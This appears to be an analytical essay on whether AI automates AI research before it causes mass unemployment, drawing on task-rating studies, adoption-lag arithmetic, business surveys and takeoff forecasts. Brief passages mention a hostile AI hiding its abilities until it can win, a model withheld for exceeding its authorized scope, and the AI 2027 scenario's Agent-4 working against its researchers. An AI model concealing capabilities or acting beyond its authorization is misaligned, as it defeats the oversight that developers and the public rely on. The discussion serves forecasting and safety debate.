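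Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research because it involves physical tasks, such as preparing tissue samples, that AI research doesn't. Both fields require operating software, working with colleagues and staying coherent over a long project. AI made considerable progress on these skills in 2026, much of it in AI research itself, where agents took over a lot of the engineering.

AI is still weak at research judgment, but most office jobs don't need much of it. AI could therefore be good enough to do a lot of bookkeeping and customer support while people still choose the experiments at AI companies, which is a separate reason to agree with Erdil and Barnett. Karnofsky argues that research could be automated first, but his argument is about AI that leaves workers with no job to move to, so it doesn't rule this out.

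### Thousands of tasks, rated by workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech group investigated whether AI is improving at many kinds of work at the same time. They describe two extremes. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at some set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at almost everything.

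They had GPT-4 pick out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent, and it chose 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic assignments based on these tasks, each containing all the necessary information. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment. Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

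Raters considered 60 percent of all answers acceptable, about 50 percent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers rated acceptable rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only slightly lower on longer tasks, falling by about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long.

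Mertens and colleagues take this as evidence of a rising tide, which would mean that many office jobs become automatable at around the same time. AI was no better at computing work than at clerical work, with success rates of 56 percent on computer and mathematical tasks and 64 percent on office and administrative support tasks. The computing tasks were about six times as long on average, which would account for roughly 5 points of the 8-percentage-point gap if length affected success as much in both fields as it did overall.

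This comparison probably understates AI's lead in programming. The models couldn't open files, run code or try again after an error, and agents at AI companies do all three. The models also had to answer in at most 700 words, and none was newer than August 2025.

Mertens and colleagues also found that AI's success rate falls much faster with task length in METR's tests of software and research tasks. The slope is about four times as steep, so a success rate of 60 percent would drop to about 34 percent on tasks ten times as long. They suspect the difference is mainly due to the kind of work, since METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers. If so, a modest improvement could take AI from failing at long research tasks to completing them, while its performance on office work rose gradually. Daniel Paleka predicts the reverse, that AI research will change gradually and other work abruptly.

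If progress continues at the same pace, the best models will complete most of the survey's tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this forecast an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. The additional ratings changed the forecast little. The paper's first version, from April 2026, used about 17,000 ratings and gave roughly 80 to 95 percent by 2029, according to IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds*.

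### How much work could GPT-4 have automated?

yams and the LessWrong commenter, who posts as Noosphere89, had their exchange around the end of 2024. One of the points at issue was whether AI that caused enough unemployment to provoke a pause would be "inches from automating AI R+D". Noosphere89 thought so. yams disagreed, because GPT-4 could already have caused that much unemployment if the costs had made sense, and yet AI progress had not exploded.

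yams, in *yams s shortform*, attributed the estimate that GPT-4 could automate about 30 percent of US work to the International Monetary Fund, and had earlier arrived at the same number independently. In about half of that work, AI would help people produce more of something for which there was plenty of demand. yams expected the other half, 15 percent of all work, to stop existing as jobs, though perhaps with one person kept on for every nine replaced.

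yams blamed a shortage of engineers for the lack of job losses so far. Someone has to break a job into parts, work out which ones AI can do and build the tools, and a small business can't match what machine-learning engineers earn elsewhere. yams had once expected AI companies to take this on, but came to think that consultancies and other intermediaries would do most of it. Employers would want guarantees about a specific role and might prefer a product made for that role even if a general one worked as well. This is a good reply to the argument that AI companies will concentrate on their own research. Other businesses can use existing models to replace workers whatever the AI companies' priorities are.

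Noosphere89 thought GPT-4 was too unreliable to automate more than 1 percent of jobs. They added that making it reliable would in practice also improve abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion, and that most people wouldn't notice those improvements.

The MIT ratings mostly support Noosphere89 about reliability. Five tasks of an hour and a half make up a working day. If a model succeeds at 60 percent of them, and its failures are independent, it would get through a whole day without a failure only 8 percent of the time:

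> 0.6^5 ≈ 0.08

At 70 percent this rises to 17 percent, and at 95 percent to 77 percent. Someone would have had to check everything GPT-4 did. Jobs could still be lost, since one person could check and correct work that several people used to do. But if that person had to redo 40 percent of it from scratch, they could cover the work of at most two and a half people, even if checking took no time. Keeping one worker for every nine replaced would require a failure rate of 10 percent or less, which the models in the survey were far from reaching on tasks of this length.

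A later simulation by MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory falls between the two estimates. AI could cover 11.7 percent of the US labor market, worth up to $1.2 trillion in wages, according to Maruccia, in *MIT study says agentic AI can already replace 11% of the US*. Despite that headline, the simulation is closer to a measure of exposure than of displacement, because it compares AI's skills with those of 151 million workers and does not measure how many of them firms could dismiss.

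Events since the exchange also fit Noosphere89's view that reliability and research ability improve together. AI agents have become reliable enough to do long stretches of engineering, and research at Anthropic has sped up, while US unemployment has stayed low. yams's observation that progress had not accelerated is now out of date, although a doubling of pace is not an intelligence explosion.

The low unemployment rate doesn't refute yams, because yams always made the 30 percent conditional on cost. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, likewise argues that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what it can do in a demonstration. Coding agents may also ease the shortage of engineers by helping consultancies adapt AI to particular jobs. If so, automating programming would bring ordinary job losses closer as well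 as speed up AI research.

### Customers pay for the computing power

AI companies need money from customers or investors to pay for the computing power their research uses. If customers have to cover the cost, AI must become useful in a good deal of ordinary work before any company can automate its research.

A company could earn that money without causing mass displacement. Suppose Anthropic had to cover $40 billion a year, roughly its recent rate of spending on computing power and infrastructure, entirely by replacing workers, and employers paid it $20,000 a year for each one:

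> $40 billion ÷ $20,000 = 2 million workers

Two million people losing their jobs is less than a quarter of the 8.5 million additional unemployed people that mass displacement would require in the United States. The 2 million would also be spread across all the countries where Anthropic has customers, and many would find other jobs. The real number is probably much lower, because customers also pay for AI that helps their staff without replacing anyone, and investors pay some of the costs in the hope of later profits.

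The result would be different if automating the rest of AI research took ten times as much spending. At the same price per worker, earning $400 billion a year would mean replacing 20 million workers. Investors might not be willing to wait for that much revenue, in which case AI companies would have to automate a lot of ordinary work to pay for their research. So Erdil and Barnett's prediction looks more plausible the more computing power it takes to automate the last parts of AI research.

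## How long job losses lag behind capability

Employers may take years to replace workers with AI that can already do their jobs, while AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. If the difference between these delays is large enough, AI will take over AI research before it causes mass job losses, even if it becomes able to do most office work long before it can do AI research.

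### Why employers wait

AI that makes too many mistakes can't yet do a job, so poor reliability mostly delays the date when AI becomes capable of it. But even once a system is reliable, employers need time to find that out. Tawil points out that people may have to check all of a model's work even if 99 percent of it is right, because they don't know where the mistakes are.

An employer needs a record of the AI working without failures before it can stop checking the AI's work. By a common statistical rule, someone who has seen n cases in a row without a failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that AI fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. A call center that gets 3,000 billing questions a day would have enough cases in one day, but a law firm that drafts 20 contracts a week would need almost three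 years. A new model might behave differently, so the firm might have to start again after each upgrade.

Tawil notes that liability for AI's errors is also unresolved, and that licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what AI may do. These rules protect license holders better than their assistants. If a lawyer has to sign every brief, the firm still needs the lawyer, but it can hire fewer juniors by having AI write the drafts.

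Dismissing people takes time and money too. American employers can dismiss most workers without giving a reason, though larger firms generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Many European countries also require severance pay and talks with workers' representatives. A firm can avoid most of this by not replacing people who leave. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. But shrinking this way is slow. If a department loses 15 percent of its staff each year and replaces none of them, it takes a little over four years to halve.

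AI can also be too expensive at first. In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using agents at a rate worth about $150,000 a year at customer prices, far more than most office workers earn. If replacing a worker took that much, replacing the 8.5 million people needed for mass displacement would cost:

> 8.5 million × $150,000 ≈ $1.3 trillion a year

That is about 32 times what Anthropic was recently spending on computing power and infrastructure. Most office jobs would probably need far less, and at $15,000 per worker the total would be only about $130 billion. Still, there might not be enough chips to replace so many people at once, and AI companies might prefer to use the chips they have for research.

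Finally, a developer can withhold a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Other employers can't adopt a withheld model, but its developer may already be using it for research. Withholding can therefore delay job losses without delaying AI research, although the delay may end as soon as a competitor releases something similar.

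### Electric motors and factory buildings

Reorganizing work can take even longer. The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the power station opened.

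A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them relatively little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done and put up lighter, single-story buildings. But owners who already had a working factory had little reason to tear it down.

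A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is a bit like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. To do without some of those staff, the company may have to combine data from incompatible systems, decide who checks the AI's output, and reorganize its teams. Tawil thinks consultants, in-house teams and startups will help with these changes, but says that on the skeptical view they could still take years or decades.

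The comparison with electrification probably exaggerates the delay for office work. Electrification required wiring and often a new building, whereas office workers already have computers that can run AI. Computers are a better comparison in that respect, but they also took decades to clearly affect productivity.

### "AI as normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest argument that AI adoption will be slow. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because developing a better model is only the first step in a long process.

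Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages and illustrate them with programming. Language models are the invention. An AI code editor built on them is an innovation, meaning a useful product. Early adoption comes when individuals make simple apps with it, and adaptation comes when people change what they do in response, for instance by having software made just for them. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, applies the idea to law firms. A new model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, but the technology spreads only when many firms adopt the tool.

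Each stage has its own obstacles, so a breakthrough in the first may do little to speed up the others. Good test scores don't show that a product is useful. According to Tawil, Narayanan and Kapoor's tests found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability brought only modest gains in reliability. Developers must then find and fix the unusual cases in which a product fails, which is part of why self-driving cars took more than two decades. After that, people have to learn new skills and organizations have to change.

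The weak point in this argument is the assumption that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that slow early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory, AI can already write the software that connects it to a firm's records. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI might learn new jobs faster than displaced workers can retrain for them.

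Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly seems most likely to hold in hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and the law limits what AI may do, and least likely to hold in programming. Their argument implies that if AI spreads slowly everywhere except in the companies that build it, AI research is more likely to be automated while most people still have their jobs.

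### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In mid-November 2025, 17.3 percent said yes, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share reached 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 25 percent in the period ending November 1.

Two changes in wording make the series harder to compare over time. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the share under that wording at about 10 percent in late 2025. The newer question covers any business function. In October 2026, after an executive order by President Trump, the bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share of firms answering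 "do not know" then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

Between the two changes, the share rose by about 8 percentage points a year. If that continued, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. Large firms are well ahead: about 41 percent of those with 250 or more employees were using it by October 2026. Large firms also lead abroad. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports OECD estimates that 20 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52 percent of those with at least 250. Smaller firms have more trouble paying for AI and finding people with the right skills. Firms also struggle to connect AI to existing systems and are often unsure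 what the law requires.

Other surveys give much higher figures because their respondents and questions differ. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for only an hour and a half a week on average.

Use of this kind is weak evidence of how soon people will lose their jobs. In August 2026 McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. The pattern is similar at small firms. Goldman Sachs surveyed people who had been through its training program for small businesses and found that 86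 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Integrating AI into a business may affect jobs more than workers' use of it does. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a longer set of Census questions from the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Only 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI, but employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into their business functions and invested in it. After accounting for this, the researchers found no such association for workers' use of AI on individual tasks. This doesn't prove that integration caused the losses, but it fits the history of electrification, in which the large effects came after owners rebuilt their factories.

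### More code, but not much more software

Software companies should have some of the shortest adoption lags outside AI research, but even those lags can be fairly long. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into its software) and paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

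Output hardly changed at first. A study of 802 developers found that they produced about 12 percent more when they started using AI, and then kept improving with practice. The company got close to its target only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement, when it was labeling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The gains were largest in code begun since 2022 and almost absent from older code, much as electric motors were most useful in new factories.

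Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The researchers consider the results an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI.

An increase in code also doesn't bring an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers saved 40 percent more changes to their code with autocomplete, 140 percent more once they also had interactive coding agents, and 180 percent more with autonomous ones. But they started only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software, according to MIT Sloan, and downloads from app stores did not rise to match.

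Demirer and colleagues blame the steps that people still do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is only 0.25, well below the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed for AI research. With 0.25 in the same formula, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about a quarter:

> (1/2)^(0.25 ÷ (0.25 − 1)) ≈ 1.26

This limit applies to recent tools and would rise if AI learned to do the human steps too. For now, a firm whose AI writes nearly all the code can't dismiss nearly all its programmers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives a similar example from another kind of work. If AI got better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff would still have to understand the questions and think of good follow-ups during the recording. Jobs can therefore survive the automation of many of their tasks, and it is hard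 to predict which tasks will be automated last.

### Putting numbers into the rule

Job losses come first only if AI becomes able to do ordinary jobs far enough ahead of AI research to make up for their longer lag. The numbers below are illustrations, since nobody has measured either lag. Suppose AI companies take three months to adopt AI that can do their research, and other employers take four years to adopt AI that can do ordinary work:

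> 48 months − 3 months = 45 months

For mass job losses to come first, AI would have to be able to do enough ordinary jobs to cause them at least 45 months before it could do AI research. If it became able to do AI research in January 2030, it would have to have been able to do those jobs by April 2026. That seems doubtful, given how much of earlier models' work people still had to check or redo.

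With a lag of one year for ordinary work, the result is quite different:

> 12 months − 3 months = 9 months

AI would then have until April 2029 to become capable of the ordinary jobs. Someone who thinks bookkeeping and customer support are easier to automate than research judgment could reasonably expect AI to meet that deadline. Even if the capability dates stay the same, whether mass job losses come before or after the automation of AI research can therefore depend entirely on how quickly employers act.

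The lag before mass displacement is also shorter than the time an average employer takes to adopt AI. Mass displacement requires an additional 5 percent of the labor force to be unemployed, so a minority of fast-moving companies could cause it if they employed enough people. Large firms adopt AI sooner, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18 percent of firms that used AI around the start of 2026 accounted for 32 percent of employment. But some displaced workers would find new jobs while slower employers were still adopting AI, so the fast-moving companies would have to displace considerably more than 5 percent of the labor force.

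### Why the lag could be short

Much of the delay comes from reorganizing work around the AI. Companies would need to do less of this if AI could work like a remote employee, using the same email, files and software as everyone else, because managers already know how to assign work to people they never meet. Such an AI could also work around the clock, and Tawil adds that its employer would pay no payroll taxes or health insurance for it.

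AI that could do a job without engineers first setting everything up would have to cope with missing files, vague instructions and habits that nobody has written down. It would have to be more capable than AI that needs the setup, so it would probably arrive later. That delay would offset part of the time saved by the shorter lag. For example, if such an AI arrived two years later but cut the lag from four years to one, job losses would come only one year sooner.

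Job losses could also come from competition by new companies that use AI from the start. These companies have no old software to replace and no staff to dismiss. If they charge less and attract enough customers, slower competitors may have to cut jobs or close, even if they never adopted AI themselves. This could happen quickly in bookkeeping or translation, where customers can easily switch, but it would take longer in banking or health care, where a new firm needs licenses, capital and people's trust.

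A recession could cause many delayed layoffs to happen at once. When business is good, managers may keep more staff than they need because layoffs are disruptive. When sales fall, they have to cut costs, and with AI available they might not rehire when sales recover. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012), the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all the job losses in the middle-skill occupations that had been shrinking for decades happened during downturns. A recession could also make investors less willing to pay for computing power, so it might both bring job losses forward and delay the automation of AI research.

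A firm that already uses AI assistants has contracts with suppliers and some experience of where the technology fails, and its records may be in better order. It could adopt a more capable model much faster than a firm that had never used AI. The slow adoption of 2026 may therefore make later adoption faster, though less so at firms where only a few employees use AI, and only occasionally.

### Lags in AI research

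Three months may be too short for AI research. OpenAI's researchers took more than half a year to go from modest to heavy use of agents. The agents' limitations probably caused some of that delay, but researchers also had to learn what they could safely hand over. Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. New automated researchers may also have to wait for computing power, as human researchers do.

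An AI company would find it especially hard to check whether AI makes good decisions about which methods to use in its largest training runs. Suppose AI made five such decisions a year, and all of them were good. After six years and 30 decisions, the company could conclude from the 3/n rule only that AI gets fewer than 10 percent of them wrong. It would have to trust AI on much weaker evidence or leave people in charge. It might take that risk to keep up with competitors, and it could get some evidence from smaller experiments, though their results don't always carry over to large models. People could also keep approving the decisions without slowing research much.

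Safety problems can also delay adoption inside AI companies. A model that acts beyond what it is authorized to do may be too dangerous to give customers, and it could also do a lot of damage with access to its developer's own code and computers. If the developer restricts internal use too, that slows AI research as well as other work.

If such delays added nine months, the lag for AI research would be a year. With a four-year lag for ordinary work, mass job losses would come first only if AI could do ordinary jobs more than three years before it could do AI research. But if other employers also took only a year, AI would take over the two kinds of work in the order it became able to do them.

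## Forecasts and scenarios of which comes first

Most forecasters give a date for mass job losses or for the automation of AI research, but not both. Compared with each other, their dates suggest that AI research will be automated several years before AI causes mass job losses. But the gap is hard to interpret, because the people who give early dates for research mostly expect AI to improve very fast, and those who give late dates for job losses may not.

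### Does the economy have to change first?

The oldest version of the dispute is about economic output. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. It now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of extraordinary growth, driven by AI still well short of superintelligence.

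Eliezer Yudkowsky expects no such period. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes Christiano's basic argument that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before a good one. Ships, computers and chess programs, for example, all improved along fairly smooth curves. On this view, AI slightly less capable than superintelligence would still be worth a great deal, so companies would sell it and the economy would grow.

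Yudkowsky has two practical objections. One is regulation. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval and manufacturing still take much longer. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The other objection is that an AI with hostile aims would have a reason to hide its abilities until it could win, so its effect on the economy would be smaller than its abilities would allow.

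He also doubts that a nearly complete technology has nearly the full effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor worked, physicists had an almost identical pile that did nothing useful. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

Christiano makes the good point that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change to their brains could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful, so they will probably have already made any easy change that would make their products ten times better. He adds that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that "before" could mean five days rather than five years.

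Events since then favor Christiano's view on research. AI has been moderately good at speeding up AI research for many months, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was still only about a doubling of the pace. Yudkowsky's view on the economy has held up better than one might have expected, since AI writes most of the code at a leading company while US unemployment is 4 percent. The dispute remains unsettled because it is about AI more powerful than anything available in 2026. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. When Alexander wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction a 69 percent chance of coming true, about four points lower than before the debate.

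Even if Christiano is right, people might get little warning. A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI's output is added to people's output and triples every year. If people produce 1 unit a year throughout, the total develops like this:

> 1 + 0.01 → 1 + 0.04 → 1 + 0.11 → 1 + 0.33 → 1 + 1 → 1 + 3

The total first doubles within a year in the last step, when it goes from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, it goes from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in what people produce would make that a full doubling. This meets Christiano's condition, although AI was producing only about 1 percent as much as people at the start of those four years and 11 percent halfway through.

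Output can double without anyone losing a job, as in this example, and unemployment can rise steeply while the economy grows much more slowly than 19 percent a year. Christiano's prediction therefore gives some reason to expect AI to be widely used before takeoff, but it doesn't imply that mass job losses come first.

### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argues that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He is more concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could happen well before AI does any visible damage, for example when a company finishes training a dangerous system.

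His argument has the same structure as the comparison between jobs and AI research. Faster growth requires certain AI abilities and then time for businesses to use them, while the point of no return requires other abilities and a different delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come before AI speeds up the world economy. Speeding up the economy means replacing many workers, so the AI has to be cheaper than they are. But a political faction could find a single system's advice worth a million dollars a day. A political takeover also might not need the testing and factories that new products do. Governments in a new cold war might also keep the best AI off the market.

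Another of his scenarios is closer to the automation of AI research. AI tools for research improve so quickly that by the time one generation has raised economic growth, researchers have built several better ones, at least one of them dangerous. At that point, employers are still adopting AI that the developers consider obsolete.

He also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and the people they had conquered could do little to reverse this, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, since other cases might support the opposite conclusion.

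One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent, and that AI able to do this might already be able to do something irreversible. His argument seems to apply to mass job losses too, since AI also does 30 percent of tasks in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. It is weaker for smaller effects, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before AI does 30 percent of all tasks, and they may already have begun to.

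Kokotajlo doesn't claim to have shown which comes first. He thinks the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates, and he accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better indicator than world output.

### What AI can do and what it changes

Tom Davidson tries to estimate the speed of takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by how much people earn doing them. "Readily" means that employers would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritized doing so.

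He starts by guessing how much harder the second kind of AI is to train. His best guess is that it takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. That is four factors of ten. If human effort alone raises effective compute by half a factor of ten each year, then:

> 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years

AI that helps with research speeds this up, and its profits attract more investment, which lowers the estimate to about five years. When Davidson varies the assumptions to reflect their uncertainty, the median falls to about three years. His personal estimate is also three years, with a 10 percent chance that it takes less than four months and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 20 years.

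The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, separates the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its effects on the world, and either can be faster. If regulation and safety concerns keep capable AI out of most workplaces and then ease over decades, its effects will grow slowly even after a sudden advance in capabilities. If employers adopt more capable AI more quickly, the effects could grow faster than the capabilities. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators because dangerous capabilities could exist long before they show up in the economy.

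His three-year estimate makes the adoption lag very important. If other employers are four years behind, as in the more cautious of the earlier illustrations, then on the day AI can do all cognitive work, they are using AI from a year before it could do 20 percent of it. If they are only one year behind, they are using AI from two-thirds of the way through the takeoff and could be dismissing people in large numbers. A fast takeoff therefore makes it more likely that AI research is automated before mass displacement, unless adoption speeds up too.

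However, Davidson's model can't settle which comes first, because its assumptions partly determine the order. It assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and it leaves out the delay between developing AI and using it. The model also dates from 2023, before AI agents did much research. Its median date for AI able to do all cognitive work was 2043.

### *AI 2027*, step by step

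*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario that covers both jobs and AI research in a single timeline. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. The scenario's speedups in AI research refer to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power.

| Date | AI research at OpenBrain | Jobs and the public |
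|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Progress is 1.5 times as fast as without AI | Some people automate routine parts of their jobs |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain keeps improving Agent-1 | AI takes some jobs and creates others; junior software engineers struggle; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 makes progress 3 times as fast | OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding; progress is 4 times as fast | Agent-3 also stays inside the company |
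| June 2027 | Progress is 10 times as fast; most human researchers can't usefully contribute | Few outsiders know how far AI has come |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain keeps the full Agent-3 for itself | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap remote worker; hiring of new programmers nearly stops |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person; progress is 50 times as fast | The government has already turned to job training and unemployment insurance to calm the public |
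| October 2027 | Researchers warn that Agent-4 may be working against them | A leaked memo about Agent-4 sets off a massive backlash |

The order of events in the scenario results largely from OpenBrain's choices. The company trains its models to be especially good at AI research because it wants to stay ahead of American and Chinese competitors, and it keeps the best ones for its own use. In May 2027 the president's advisers wonder whether an economic crisis is coming, but they expect to have some time before it arrives because OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-2 or Agent-3.

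At the scenario's "Self-improving AI" stage in June 2027, the best human researchers still contribute judgment about what to try, and research would go half as fast without them. This falls slightly short of the automation of AI research as defined here, but OpenBrain could already do without people if it had to, because half of a tenfold speedup is still five times the ordinary pace. Full automation comes in August, when AI in the scenario outperforms people at every intellectual task in AI research. Superintelligence follows in December in the version where OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

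Some people therefore lose jobs to AI at least eight months before it takes over AI research. The main timeline gives no unemployment rate, but employers get the cheap remote worker only about a month before AI research is automated, and very few could reorganize in that time. If unemployment rose by five percentage points in this scenario, it would almost certainly happen after the automation of AI research, though perhaps not long after.

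The dates are less firm than the monthly headings make them look. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do), but their median dates were later. They also thought the progress from AI that does most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

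### Superintelligence in a world "otherwise unchanged"

Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains its logic in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Skeptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow progress in AI, and they expect regulations and the time it takes to build factories to slow its use. If both slowdowns are serious, AI would get a little better, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then get a little better again. This would take decades, and people would lose jobs throughout.

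*AI 2027* depends on rejecting the first obstacle. Alexander says about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. He estimates that if algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed the same, AI overall would improve about five times as fast. He accepts that experiments need computing power, but thinks smarter or faster researchers could get more out of it. Most of the AI researchers his team asked said AI assistants would speed up their work somewhat without extra computing power. He expects many such gains to compound into a takeoff lasting about a year.

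AI companies would then have superintelligences in a data center while the world was "otherwise unchanged". The companies would not yet have faced most of the physical and legal obstacles, because improving software requires no new factories or permits. They might not even have very good consumer products, since they would rather use their computing power to improve AI further.

The phrase exaggerates a little, since *AI 2027* itself includes job losses and protest. But it is accurate about factories, laws and most workplaces, which would still be organized around people. The step from "somewhat faster" to superintelligence within about a year is the weakest part of the argument, because estimates of the returns to research effort are too uncertain to show that the gains would compound like this.

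In this scenario, mass job losses could come soon after AI research is automated. Alexander compares the transformation of the economy to Ford's Willow Run factory, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the US government's request. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year. Alexander says he is skeptical, though he has only general reasons to object. Even at Ford's pace, most workers would feel the effects within a few years.

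### How the scenario compares with late 2026

*AI 2027* describes late 2026 fairly well. In its scenario, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. Employment of young developers had in fact fallen while coding-heavy occupations as a whole kept growing, though AI's part in this is disputed. The scenario is also right that AI would create jobs, at least in building data centers, as well as eliminate them.

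AI 2027's figures for AI companies have also been close to the real ones. Its fictional company OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing power in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at close to that annual rate by the third quarter.

The pace of research is harder to compare. By January 2027 the latest version of Agent-1 could double the speed of algorithmic progress. METR's findings for October 2026 imply that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of progress, as the scenario assumes, and the other half has not sped up, the algorithmic half must be moving about 2.6 times as fast:

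> 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8

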